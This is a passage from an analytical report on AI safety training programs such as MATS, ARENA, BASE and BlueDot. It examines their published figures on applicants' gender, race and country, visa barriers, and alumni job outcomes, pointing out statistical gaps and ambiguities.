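| All four | 194 of 2,376 (8.2%) | 77 of 989 (7.8%) | 7 of 70 (10.0%) |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in 7.0 and 9.0 but at a lower rate in 8.0 and 10.0. The next table shows women's share of the people counted and the share of completed applications that the counts exclude.

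| Cohort | Women among applicants who gave a gender | Women among those who passed | Completed applications not in the gender counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 24% | 30% | 41% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 21% | 42% |
| 9.0 | 29% | 31% | 46% |
| 10.0 | 31% | 28% | 38% |

The share of women among those who passed varies a lot because so few people pass. In every round, the number of women who passed was within four of the number expected from their share of applicants.

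Among applicants who gave their gender, women's share rose steadily between MATS 7.0 and 10.0, by seven percentage points in total. The number of women grew by a factor of 3.4 and the number of men by 2.4. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of this size in groups this large. But MATS took the answers from different parts of its application data in different rounds, so the form may have asked the question at different points, and some of the rise could reflect who chose to answer.

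By MATS's own counts, the share of non-binary applicants fell from 2.7% in 7.0 to 1.8% in 10.0, although MATS writes that this share has grown too. The numbers are too small to establish a trend.

### Pooling the four rounds

Combining the rounds gives a more precise comparison than any single round. Across all four, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, a difference of −0.4 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance, is:

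√(0.078 × 0.922 ÷ 989 + 0.082 × 0.918 ÷ 2,376) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about −2.4 to +1.6 points.

This makes a very large gap unlikely among applicants who gave their gender. If women had passed at half the men's rate, for example, the difference would have been about −4 points. But women could still have been about a quarter less likely to pass than men, or about a quarter more likely, and applicants would care about a gap of that size. At the lower end of the interval, about 24 fewer women passed over the four rounds than would have at the men's rate.

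Pooling the rounds makes little difference here, though it can mislead when both the pass rate and the share of women change from round to round. If women had passed at the same rate as men in each round, about 81 women would have passed instead of 77.

### Missing answers and repeat applicants

The gender counts omit 2,403 of the 5,838 completed applications (about 41%) that MATS recorded for these rounds. They omit 830 people from MATS 10.0, so women could have made up anywhere from 20% to 57% of that round's applicants.

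The 830 people missing from the gender counts may have passed at a slightly higher rate than those included. The counts include 107 people who passed in MATS 10.0, but MATS reports that streams ranked 189 applicants in total. MATS records passing the bar separately from being ranked, but if the two are nearly the same, about 82 of the missing people passed, or 9.9%, compared with 7.8% of those in the counts.

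If the missing people had the same mix of genders as everyone else, but the women among them passed at half the men's rate, the gap between men and women in 10.0 would be about 3 points instead of 1.3.

The outcome is also less certain for the older rounds, because MATS has a direct record of who passed in 9.0 and 10.0 but uses a substitute measure for 7.0 and 8.0. In the two later rounds alone, the difference is −0.6 points, with an interval from about −3.2 to +2.0, which is close to the pooled result but less precise.

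The interval treats every application as coming from a different person, but some people applied in several rounds. This probably makes the interval somewhat too narrow.

Repeat applicants could also create a gap between men and women. MATS found that streams in 10.0 ranked returning applicants at more than twice the rate of first-time applicants. Because women's share of applicants has been growing, a woman applying in 2026 may be more likely than a man to be applying for the first time. If 20% of women and 29% of men were returning applicants (figures invented for illustration), this alone would produce a gap of about 0.8 points, more than half of the gap in 10.0. To test this explanation, MATS would need to compare men and women who are applying for the first time.

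Even with complete data, equal pass rates wouldn't show that MATS treated equally qualified people equally. If women who are unsure of their chances are less likely to apply than equally unsure men, the women who do apply may be stronger on average than the men. Equal pass rates would then mean that women faced a higher standard. If the women who applied had less research experience on average, equal pass rates could mean that they faced a lower standard.

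A better test would compare men and women who applied to the same streams with similar publications and experience. Matching them on MATS's composite score would be less useful, because the comparison would not detect any bias in the score itself.

### What partly blinded review could change

MATS scored applications for 10.0 centrally before streams reviewed them. It describes this process as partially blinded, meaning that it hid some information about applicants from the people judging them. Reviewers who can't see an applicant's name can't be influenced by the gender it suggests.

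Blinding can't change who applies, or which jobs, supervisors and publications applicants already had. Other details, such as membership of a society for women in computing, can still reveal a person's gender. Blinding also ends at an interview, where the mentor meets the applicant.

Across MATS 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 combined, women passed at a rate 0.3 percentage points above men's, and in 10.0 their rate was 1.3 points below men's. This is a shift of 1.6 points against women, with a 95% interval from about 5.6 points against them to 2.4 points in their favour. MATS is right that no dramatic change is visible, but the published counts are too small to detect a modest change or rule out a fairly large one.

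The rounds are also hard to divide into before and after, because MATS had already made the 9.0 review partly central. If 9.0 is grouped with 10.0 instead of the earlier rounds, women's pass rate was 0.2 points below men's before the change and 0.6 points below afterwards, so the gap barely changed. Even a clearer result could not have isolated the effect of blinding, because MATS introduced central scoring by language models in the same round. MATS plans to keep tracking these outcomes and expects a better comparison once it has data from 11.0 and 12.0.

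### Race

MATS also compared outcomes by race for the six largest groups in the same four rounds. It warns that the groups are small, many answers are missing for 9.0, and most intervals are wide.

The confidence interval for a small group can be wide. One of the 25 non-binary applicants in 10.0 passed, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 19.5%, which is compatible with a pass rate far below men's or more than twice men's. MATS included racial groups with as few as ten applicants in a round. If ten people each had an 8% chance of passing, there would be about a 43% chance that none of them passed.

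The race figures therefore can't show whether MATS treats racial groups equally. Pooling rounds would help, as it does for gender, but the gaps in 9.0 would remain. Race also overlaps with country of residence, so a difference between racial groups could partly reflect differences in schooling or access to research jobs.

### Research interests and the choice of mentors

Men and women who apply to MATS tend to be interested in different kinds of research. MATS compared the percentages of men and women interested in each research area among 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds who had given their gender. Of the areas that interested men more, mechanistic interpretability had the largest gap, and of those that interested women more, AI governance did. Women were also more interested in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with people and one another.

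MATS suggested that the fields people come from might explain this. It put men at about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, and women at about 60% of people in the humanities. This explanation remains a guess without data on applicants' fields of study.

The comparison covers only about a third of the 2,062 completed applications to the two rounds. It also seems to conflict with MATS's later statement that it didn't collect demographic data in the summer 2024 round. The winter 2024–25 gender counts include only 517 people, so the other 202 or so must have given their gender another way, perhaps on a separate form.

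MATS called governance a "female-dominated" interest. A larger share of women than men chose it, but women may still have been a minority of the people interested. In MATS 7.0, 377 men and 126 women gave their gender. If a topic had attracted 20% of the men and 40% of the women, it would have drawn about 75 men and 50 women.

Because of these differences, MATS can change the share of women in a cohort by moving places between streams, even if every stream accepts men and women at the same rate. Suppose women are 20% of applicants to a program's interpretability streams and 45% of applicants to its governance streams. At equal acceptance rates, a cohort with 60 places in interpretability and 40 in governance would include 30 women. Moving 20 of the interpretability places to governance would raise that to 35.

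MATS makes choices of this kind when it selects mentors, because it relies partly on expert opinions of their research directions. The list of mentors may also influence who applies, as when MATS had almost no mentors for policy researchers.

The skills that streams look for could have a similar effect. MATS found that interpretability streams in 10.0 favoured applicants who scored highly for mathematics in its automated review of their materials. If women applying to those streams were less likely than men to have studied mathematics, this preference would lower their chances, even if no mentor considered gender.

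Differences between tracks could also explain a small gap in overall pass rates. MATS reports that streams ranked 147 of the 1,683 people who chose the Empirical track (8.7%), but only 30 of the 445 who chose Policy & Strategy (6.7%). If 40% of women and 20% of men applied only to Policy & Strategy, everyone else applied only to Empirical, and men and women passed at the same rate within each track, the overall rates would be 7.9% for women and 8.3% for men. That gap is the same size as the pooled gap. Real applicants often choose several tracks, so the actual effect would not match this calculation exactly.

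MATS has since widened its range of subjects. It listed seven tracks for its winter 2027 round, including biosecurity and one for founders and people who build up the field. If those subjects attract a different mix of people, the share of women among applicants could change for that reason alone.

### ARENA and ML Safety Scholars

ARENA reported that women made up six of 27 participants (22%) in ARENA 6.0 and ten of 29 (34%) in ARENA 7.0, and described the increase as significant. It later reported seven women among 26 participants (27%) in the next round. Each change was three or four people, so both may be due to chance. Across the three rounds, 23 of 82 participants (28%) were women, the same share as among people who passed the mentors' bar in MATS 10.0.

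ARENA's figures cover the people who attended, a slightly different group from those it selected. For the 7.0 round, ARENA selected 34 applicants, nine of whom couldn't attend, and added four people who had impressed it in earlier rounds. For 8.0, it selected 35, of whom eight couldn't attend and one left partway through. Calculating acceptance rates by gender would also require the gender of every applicant, and ARENA received about 1,220 applications over the three rounds.

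A cohort's gender balance can depend heavily on whether it is measured at entry or at graduation. Of the 63 graduates of the 2022 ML Safety Scholars course, 78% were men, 19% were women and 3% were non-binary or another gender. Woodside found that women's odds of dropping out had been 5.5 times men's, with an 80% interval from 2.6 to 12.

Women must therefore have been more than 19% of the students admitted. Woodside also gives the percentage of women who left for each of several reasons, and those percentages are all consistent with a total of about 30 women. That would be roughly 29% of admitted students, counting 63 graduates and 41 dropouts. About 12 women graduated, so perhaps 60% of the women dropped out, compared with about 31% of everyone else. These are rough estimates, partly because staff had to judge the gender of students who left before the final survey.

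Women left more often than men for personal, family or health reasons (20% versus 9%). Staff also detected plagiarism by a larger share of the women who dropped out than of the men. Woodside thought clearer rules on extensions and more individual support might have kept more women on the course, and regretted not following up more with students who fell behind, especially women.

BlueDot Impact and SPAR appear not to publish figures on participants' gender. BlueDot's omission matters more because BlueDot is larger. The share of women entering AI safety through online courses could change considerably without affecting the published figures.

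### Programs for women

Some programs admit only people from groups that are under-represented in AI safety. Athena, a research mentorship program for women, had 13 fellows and 12 mentors in its first round, plus two people who attended only a week-long retreat in Oxford. It aimed to give women experience and contacts in a field whose culture it considered unwelcoming to them. It planned a second round for early 2025 and sought donations because it had not yet secured funding. A listing titled *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* later advertised ten weeks of remote mentoring and a retreat, with an August 2025 deadline.

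The post *Announcing Athena* cited research on the benefits of women's participation and of single-sex groups to justify the program. One commenter checked the sources and found that one study had seven participants, another had 74, and neither had a control group. The commenter would have accepted a simpler argument, that some women prefer single-sex programs and offering one would help recruit them. Another commenter thought the best argument was that AI safety needs everyone it can get, so putting off capable women harms the field whether or not mixed teams do better research. Athena's organizer replied that the program was based mainly on interviews with women in the field and that the studies were supplementary.

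A program that aims to bring in people who would otherwise stay away needs to know how many of its participants would have entered the field anyway. Neel Nanda raised this when Athena, a program for women, was seeking donations, pointing out that fellows who went on to MATS might have got in without it. Claire Short, who ran Athena, had not asked participants about this directly. Athena did ask whether the program would offer advantages they couldn't find elsewhere, and 10 of the 12 people who answered said yes. That suggests they valued a program for women, but it doesn't show what they would have done without one.

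In summer 2023, Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a narrower mentorship program for AI forecasting projects. It was open to women, non-binary people and transgender people over 21, with any level of experience. The organizers asked participants for at least ten hours a week for about two months.

### The BASE Fellowship

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) began in late 2025 and trains Black researchers for work on AI safety, governance and security. It argues that people in current safety teams have similar backgrounds and so may make the same mistakes when predicting what could go wrong with AI. It also argues that many of the researchers it has found are outside the usual AI safety networks and that funders are unlikely to reach them.

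BASE has published more about early interest than about admissions. It received over 400 forms from people interested in the fellowship before applications opened. Its LinkedIn post announcing applications drew more than 59,000 views and 50 applications in a day, or about one application per 1,200 views. BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements in June 2024 drew about one application per 10,000 views. People had shared the BASE post 178 times, and a post shared by a friend or colleague probably attracts more applicants per view than a paid advertisement.

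BASE planned a first cohort of 20 to 40 fellows, with four weeks of training followed by eight weeks of mentored research. It asked donors for $350,950, enough to pay 30 fellows $4,800 each for 20 hours of work a week, and expected to cut the cohort to between 10 and 15 if it raised only $260,000. BASE reported in a later appeal, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, that it had raised only about $15,000 in the previous 12 months, two-thirds of it from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and advises BASE.

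BASE reports that its technical director has trained 20 fellows from the first cohort using ARENA's course materials. That is 40% of the number of first-day applications and 5% of the number of interest forms. Neither figure is an acceptance rate, because many people presumably applied after the first day and some who filled in the interest form may never have applied.

The BASE fellowship is open to members of the Black and African diaspora. Opportunities for Youth (2026) describes a selection process for the fall 2026 round that is much like MATS's. Applicants who pass an initial review take a coding test or a work test, depending on their track. They then apply to particular mentors' projects, and BASE makes the final offers after the mentors have chosen.

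BASE also runs a 12-week online version of the ARENA course for up to 20 people, held at weekends so participants can keep their jobs. It planned a 16-week course for another 20, starting in February, with some sessions in person.

BASE and Athena both treat MATS as a possible next step for their fellows, so the two programs could eventually affect MATS's figures. Athena's 13 fellows are too few to explain much of the increase in women applying, from 126 in MATS 7.0 to 430 in MATS 10.0. BASE's fellows could noticeably increase the number of Black applicants in a single round, but if 20 of them applied, only one or two would pass at the average rate of about 8%.

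## Countries and locations

A training program's country statistics can refer to people's citizenship, where they lived when they applied, where they studied, or where they worked during or after the program. A Brazilian citizen who applies while studying in Toronto and then joins MATS in Berkeley counts under Brazil by citizenship, Canada by residence and place of study, and the United States by place of work during the program. If they later take a job in London, they count under the United Kingdom by place of work after the program.

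Some programs combine country of origin and country of residence in one question. Condor Camp prepares university students from the Global South for careers in AI safety. On its *Condor Global Southeast Asia* interest form, students give either their Southeast Asian country of origin or the country where they are based. A Vietnamese student living in Singapore could give either, so a table of the answers would mix origin with residence.

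In its call for the Summer 2026 round, MATS said people of all nationalities could apply and that roughly half of its fellows were international. It didn't define "international" or say whether the figure covered all its fellows to date or only a recent cohort. A group of 100 fellows might include 45 Americans living in the US, five Americans living abroad, 20 foreign citizens at US universities and 30 foreign citizens living abroad. International fellows would then make up 50% of the group by citizenship but 35% by residence.

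### The ML Safety Scholars list

Woodside published a country list for ML Safety Scholars, an online summer course held in 2022, and a list of the universities that students attended. The table compares the two lists, with each university counted under the country where it is located.

| Country | Graduates by country | Graduates by university |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 7 |
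| Canada | 5 | 5 |
| Australia | 3 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 3 |
| Ireland | 2 | 2 |
| India | 2 | 1 |
| Singapore | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 2 |
| Croatia, Denmark and Indonesia | 1 each | 1 each |
| Estonia and Turkey | 1 each | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 60 |

Both lists cover only the 63 graduates, and each has slightly fewer than 63 people. The US accounts for 52% of the 62 graduates in the country list, and the US, UK, Canada, Australia and Ireland together account for 81%. The list includes no country in Africa or Latin America.

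Woodside doesn't say what question the country list is based on. The US, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates each have one more graduate by university than by country, but only one graduate is missing from the country list, so at least two must be listed under a country other than the one where they studied. They may have given their nationality or the country where they were spending the summer. Woodside's analysis describes students both as "from" the US and as "based in" it.

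The 41 students who dropped out don't appear in the list. Depending on where they came from, the US share of everyone admitted could have been from 31% to 71%. Woodside found no significant link between being from the US and dropping out, which makes the extremes unlikely.

Woodside also compared graduates' survey answers by region. Those based in Asia were the least likely to report spending more than 30 hours a week on the course, and those in Europe the most likely. But only seven graduates on the list were in Asia, even counting Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so one or two answers could have accounted for much of the difference.

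### BlueDot's finding on richer countries

In BlueDot's March 2024 alignment course, 94% of strong participants came from countries with GDP per head above $20,000, compared with 81% of other participants. Jones wrote that strong participants mostly come from richer countries, but so did most of the others. Poorer countries therefore supplied 6% of strong participants and 19% of the rest. If a quarter of all participants had been strong (an invented figure), about 28% of those from richer countries would have been strong, compared with about 10% of those from poorer ones.

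Jones doesn't say how many people the percentages cover, only that BlueDot lacked country data for some. The 94% could be, for example, 47 out of 50 people or 15 out of 16. If strong participants were no more likely than others to come from a richer country, a share that high would occur less than 1% of the time with 50 people and about 16% of the time with 16.

Participants counted as "strong" if BlueDot had rated their application "strong yes", if they produced a high-quality project, or if their facilitator singled them out. Most qualified through their projects, according to Jones, and the weight staff gave to clear writing may have favored people working in their first language. The finding therefore doesn't show that people from richer countries were more able, or that they later contributed more to AI safety.

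Jones suggested three explanations. People in richer countries may have had a better education, particularly in communication and reasoning, that the application process didn't pick up. They may have had more money and free time for their projects. Or they may have had better internet connections and equipment, which let them get more out of the sessions. BlueDot had already tried to reduce the last two differences with small grants for project costs and for better audio, but the project grants didn't pay people for their time.

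These explanations depend on different meanings of "country". Internet quality depends on where someone lives during the course, and education on where they grew up and studied. A Nigerian engineer living in London would count as coming from a poorer country by nationality but would have a London internet connection. Jones doesn't say which meaning BlueDot used. The GDP threshold is also ambiguous, because adjusting for local prices moves some countries above it. China, for example, was below $20,000 in 2023 at market exchange rates but above it after the adjustment.

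BlueDot could have narrowed the explanations by reporting the three ways of qualifying as strong separately. Staff rated applications before the course began, so poor connections during sessions could not have caused a gap in those ratings. A gap only in projects would point more towards a lack of time, money or equipment.

Jones decided not to consider applicants' countries in admissions decisions. Favoring people from rich countries would increase inequality and seemed unfair, especially when BlueDot might be able to address the underlying problems directly. Jones was also unsure how much weight to give other participants' experience, because one person's bad connection can spoil a discussion for the whole group.

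### Visas and places in Berkeley and London

Of the 63 MATS scholars in Winter 2023–24, 58 (92%) attended in person for at least part of the program, and the other five took part entirely remotely.

MATS now runs the program in Berkeley and London. Its *Frequently asked questions* for the Winter 2027 round says that most fellows have historically worked from Berkeley. MATS decides case by case whether a fellow can work remotely, mainly based on the mentor's preference, and strongly encourages fellows to come in person. It pays for travel and housing, which removes a large cost for fellows coming from abroad.

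MATS provides J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors, to fellows from outside the US. It sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities work 20 hours a week instead of 40. Those who need a J-1 visa can't do this in Berkeley, because the visa doesn't allow part-time participation in the US, so they would have to work remotely or from the UK.

London is a possible alternative for people who can't get a US visa, but MATS offers no visa support there, so this option is most useful to people already entitled to take part in the UK. Pivotal, whose fellowship is also in London, offers help and financial support with entry to the UK, but fellows are solely responsible for getting any visa they need. It asks people who have been refused entry before to contact staff.

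MATS used to rely on different US entry rules. In 2025, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* told fellows from countries in the US visa waiver program to apply online for permission to travel, which took three days. Others needed a B-1 business visitor visa, which could take much longer depending on their country of origin. Fellows who received offers on the same day could therefore have very different chances of arriving on time. For Winter 2027, MATS plans to send offers in early to mid-November, roughly nine to eleven weeks before the program starts on 19 January.

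Visa rules can also affect who applies, because people who expect to be refused a visa may not spend hours on an application. Even if MATS accepted applicants from every country at the same rate, its cohort could have few people from countries whose citizens struggle to get visas.

The MATS stipend may attract people in low-wage countries more than Americans. MATS pays $1,600 a week for full-time work, and the published rate doesn't vary by country. That is a pay cut for many American software engineers but a large raise for people in countries with low wages. When MATS cut the stipend before Winter 2023–24, it heard of one person who had decided not to apply because of the lower pay, but it didn't say where that person lived.

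A fellow's location can also change within a single program. MATS reports that the 36 scholars in its 2024 extension worked in London, in Berkeley or remotely. Someone who spent the winter in Berkeley and the spring in London would count under the US in the main program's table and under the UK in the extension's.

### Time zones and language in online courses

Online courses avoid most of these barriers. People who take one with BlueDot Impact need no visa and can keep their jobs. For its technical course, BlueDot Impact runs groups across time zones and tries to match people to one that fits their schedule. But participants still need a reliable internet connection, enough English to follow a live discussion, and free time at the same hours as about eight other people.

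EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, ran the forerunner of BlueDot's alignment course in summer 2021 with 168 participants and 28 facilitators, and said most were based outside the UK. The course's scheduling tool caused serious problems for people outside the British time zone. Rescheduling was especially hard for groups spread across distant time zones, and unsuitable times were among the main reasons people gave for missing talks. About 13% of those who answered the final survey felt only partly able or unable to contribute to discussions. Some mentioned a language barrier, while others thought they knew less than the rest of their group.

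Only 83 of the 168 participants filled in that survey, and people who had left because of the schedule or the language may have been less likely to answer. The published demographics covered age, gender and ethnicity but not country.

ML Safety Scholars offered 16 office hours a week, in which students could ask teaching assistants for help, and spread them across time zones roughly in proportion to where students were. As a result, most took place during the day in the Americas. Students in Asia also had sessions at reasonable hours, but fewer of them.

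MATS bans applicants from using language models to write any part of their application unless a test or form allows it. The rule helps MATS judge applicants' own work, but it may be harder on people who would otherwise use these tools to correct their English.

### Programs that recruit by region

ML4Good runs short in-person boot camps. On its application form for summer 2026, it asks people to choose the boot camp in their own part of the world, partly to reduce travel and partly to build regional communities. People with no boot camp nearby can register their interest instead. The mix of countries among its participants therefore depends heavily on where it holds events.

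*Spring '26 bootcamps* lists events in France, Germany, South Africa and Canada. ML4Good later announced boot camps in France for September and October and said it expected to add one in East Asia. That addition could sharply increase the number of East Asian participants even if interest in the region stayed the same.

AI Safety Camp, which runs online projects, aims to support researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a request for donations, Ellen explains that the program would give limited stipend money first to project leaders, then to team members in low-income countries, then to everyone else. For the tenth edition, it would have spent at most $28,000 on the second group and at most $78,000 on the third.

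At $1,000 each plus a 9% fee, those amounts would pay for about 25 team members in low-income countries and 71 elsewhere. This suggests that about a quarter of team members could be from low-income countries, but the estimate is rough because the amounts are upper limits, Ellen doesn't define "low-income", and the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work. If people in richer countries were less likely to ask for a stipend, the true share from low-income countries would be lower.

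*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organizers commissioned from Arb Research, followed 101 participants from three online camps. It doesn't break the results down by country, so it can't show whether people far from the main research centers benefited as much as those nearby.

### What a count of countries leaves out

MATS publishes much less about country than about education or gender. Its only figure is that roughly 50% of fellows are international, which doesn't show whether those fellows come mainly from a few rich countries or whether international applicants are more or less likely than Americans to get in.

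BlueDot Impact advertises a "growing global community". This phrase does not show how members are distributed across countries, and it would be accurate even if most of them lived in the US and UK.

The French AI safety center CeSIA reports that a cohort of AI Safety Collab, which runs introductory discussion groups with local organizations, had 236 participants across more than 30 countries. Most of them could still be from one country, since these totals don't include a count for each country.

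An unfinished report by AIS Collab Germany lists some of the round's participants by city: 32 in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow and nine in Bengaluru. In regions it calls under-represented, it lists three people in Abuja and two each in Kigali, Bishkek and Almaty. The report is inconsistent, dating the round to both spring and summer 2025 and giving the total as both 234 and 236.

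The report names 15 cities in 14 countries, which account for 122 people. It doesn't give locations for the other 112. Some of them may live elsewhere in the named countries, so the 32 people in London are a minimum for the UK, and the five in Abuja and Kigali are a minimum for Africa.

The distribution also reflects how people joined. AIS Collab Germany did little outreach for the round and relied mainly on established local groups. CeSIA lists groups in London and Hungary and a Russian-speaking group as taking part, which may help explain the numbers in London, Budapest and Moscow. A city with many interested people but no local group could have had few or no participants.

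## What alumni surveys say about later work

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in early to mid-2024 and reported that 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work. This figure combines two quite different groups, the roughly 35 people (49%) who chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and the roughly 21 (29%) who chose "Conducting alignment research independently". Control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong.

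### What respondents to the 2024 survey were doing

An independent researcher may be living on a grant, or on savings while looking for a job. The first category, people employed or interning in the field, is also broad, since it counts an internship of a few months the same as a permanent job. The 78% therefore measures what people were working on, and only about half of respondents said they were employed or interning in the field.

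Respondents could choose more than one category. When a reader asked about safety jobs at AI companies, MATS replied that people on those companies' safety teams had generally chosen alignment and control, and that some had also chosen "working/interning on AI capabilities". The figures for the two kinds of alignment work, 49% and 29%, add up to exactly 78%, so either nobody chose both or MATS added the two figures. If MATS added them, the true combined share could be slightly lower, because some people may have been counted twice.

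MATS put the share working on capabilities at 1.4%, or one person. It named three such alumni in the text, but two had answered too late to be in the statistics. Including them would raise the share to 3 of 74, or 4.1%, which MATS considered misleading because it had left out other late answers too. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The third described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, so even this category doesn't clearly separate people who left safety work from people who stayed.

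In the same survey, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) said they had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who shared more details, 64% had accepted an offer. Even if all 39 shared details, that is only about 25 people, or 35% of respondents. Others may have founded an organization, returned to a doctorate or kept a job they already had.

Of the 72 respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type was a LessWrong post (45%), which doesn't go through peer review. MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This can't mean 78% of all respondents, because only 68% had published. If it means 78% of those who had published, it is about 38 people, or just over half of all respondents. Others said MATS had brought a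 publication forward by more than six months (10%) or by one to six months (14%), and 8% said it had made the work much better.

"Possibly" is a weak answer to combine with "probably", because someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that they would never have written their paper could reasonably choose "possibly". Separate figures for the two answers would show the program's effect more clearly.

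### The alumni who didn't answer

A 46% response rate means that the first four programs had about 157 alumni, and that about 85 of them didn't answer. The share of all alumni doing alignment work depends on what those 85 were doing. The two extreme cases are:

Nobody who didn't answer was doing alignment work: 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 0 = 0.36

Everyone who didn't answer was doing alignment work: 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × 1 = 0.90

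So between 36% and 90% of all alumni were doing alignment work, and between 23% and 77% were employed or interning in the field.

The share of all alumni doing alignment work is probably below the 78% found among respondents. Alumni who have left the field are less likely to read messages from MATS, and they have little to report in a survey about alignment jobs, publications and collaborators. If those who didn't answer were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the overall share would be 57%.

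Some people may have stayed silent for the opposite reason. A researcher with a demanding job at an AI company has little time for surveys, while someone who is struggling may answer in the hope of getting help. The survey did reach people who were struggling. Job recommendations would have helped 39% of respondents, and one wrote that they had been applying for AI safety positions "for years". But people who stopped trying to work in the field are the most likely to be missing. The struggling respondents were still trying, and some probably counted towards the 78% as independent researchers.

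People who answer a survey late are sometimes more like those who never answer than those who reply at once, so their answers may give a small clue about the alumni who didn't respond. Two of the three alumni who said they worked on capabilities first answered in September 2024, after MATS had closed the data for its statistics. Two people are weak evidence, but MATS could compare everyone who answered late with everyone who answered on time.

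### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It doesn't give a response rate, but if it sent the survey to all 446 fellows it counted later that year, the rate was about 28%, well below the 46% in 2024.

The table below converts MATS's percentages into numbers of people. It covers 106 of the 123 respondents, because MATS left out anyone it couldn't match to cohort 4.0 or later. Each person appears under their latest cohort, so someone who did 6.0 and then its extension is in the 6.1 row. A "frontier lab" is a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

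| Latest cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier lab | Published since MATS | Funded since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 5.0 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 7.1 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 6 |
| 8.0 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 6 | 4 |
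| Total | 106 | 101 | 86 | 68 | 49 |

The rows have too few respondents to compare. In 5.1, four of the extension's 36 scholars responded, so each accounts for 25 percentage points.

The two employer columns are a more serious problem. They show 95% of respondents at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier lab, so at least 81 of the 106 people must be counted in both. Some overlap is reasonable, since a person on Anthropic's safety team could truthfully tick both boxes, but the figures for 8.0 and 8.1 are hard to believe as a record of employment. MATS 8.0 ran from June to August 2025, so these 33 people were either still in the program when the survey went out or had only just finished its main phase. MATS reported in its call for the next round that 75 of the 98 fellows in that cohort were continuing into a six-month extension. Yet 31 of the 33 are listed at a frontier lab. Some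 fellows may have given their mentor's employer or counted MATS itself as a safety organization, or their answers may have been misread in the analysis.

MATS treated a missing answer as "no" throughout. This can only lower a percentage, so it can't explain the employer figures. It may matter a good deal for funding and publications, because people who skipped those questions were counted as having no grant or no paper.

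The written summary doesn't match the table. It gives the share at AI safety organizations as 50–80% or more, but the lowest figure for any cohort in the table is 83%. It also ranks connections and a stronger résumé above skills, which alumni named most often. MATS could more easily defend that ranking if it had combined résumés and connections with mentors' references (21 mentions) and one-to-one support from staff (13), but respondents could name several of these, so the total would count some people more than once. Skills also came first in 2024 among the ways MATS had helped people get through job applications, at 49%, compared with 38% for career capital that employers could easily recognize.

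MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and advises treating the results as an upper limit on its impact. With a response rate of 28% and 95% of respondents at safety organizations, the share for all alumni could be from about 26% to 99%, depending on where the non-respondents work.

### Where the 80% comes from

MATS's best-known placement figure is that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. This is close to the 78% figure from 2024 but describes a different group at a later date. The description of that group became less precise over several announcements.

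| Where MATS published it | Whom it covers | In AI safety or security | Co-founded a startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for 9.0, autumn 2025 | alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | 10% |
| Call for 10.0, on a mailing list | alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | 10% |
| Call for 10.0, on the Effective Altruism Forum | "alumni" | about 80% | around 10% |
| Home page, 2026 | "alumni" | 80% | not given |

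The 9.0 call gives the fullest version, adding that these alumni include more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations. MATS doesn't say how many people graduated before 2025, but its other figures suggest between about 270 and 310. Subtracting cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 from the 446 fellows gives the lower number. Adding up the first four programs, 5.0 and 6.0 gives the higher number, which probably counts some people twice because they attended more than one program. Eighty percent of either number is a little over 200, so the two claims in the 9.0 call are consistent.

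The 80% figure seems to describe many more people when its cut-off date is left out. MATS included the date in the mailing-list version of its 10.0 call. On the Effective Altruism Forum, MATS omitted it and gave the 80% just after the total of 446 fellows, which suggests that about 357 alumni work in the field. MATS put the same percentage directly below a total of 527 on its home page, which would mean about 422. The original statement supports only about 215 to 250.

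MATS doesn't explain in any of these announcements how it arrived at the 80%. The figure may come from research that MATS mentioned in its reply to the reader who asked about jobs at AI companies. MATS said that the 2024 survey data were incomplete and that staff were separately researching where each alumnus worked, which was usually public. If so, the 80% would depend on whom staff could find and how they classified them, rather than on who chose to answer a survey. Staff would have had to decide, for example, whether a doctoral student who spends half their time on alignment "works directly" in AI safety, and whether to count someone they couldn't find as a "no" or leave them out of the total.

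The 10% who co-founded startups would be about 27 to 31 people. The number of companies would be smaller, since many have more than one founder. MATS's examples include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. The 9.0 call counts only startups that are still active. Most of the founders presumably also count towards the 80%, so the two percentages can't be added.

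MATS later reported that 75% of everyone from before 2026 was working in the field. If the older alumni stayed at 80%, then about two-thirds of those from cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 were. This estimate is rough because the numbers are rounded, but it suggests that the 80% should not be applied to recent cohorts.

### Five months after the 2024 extension

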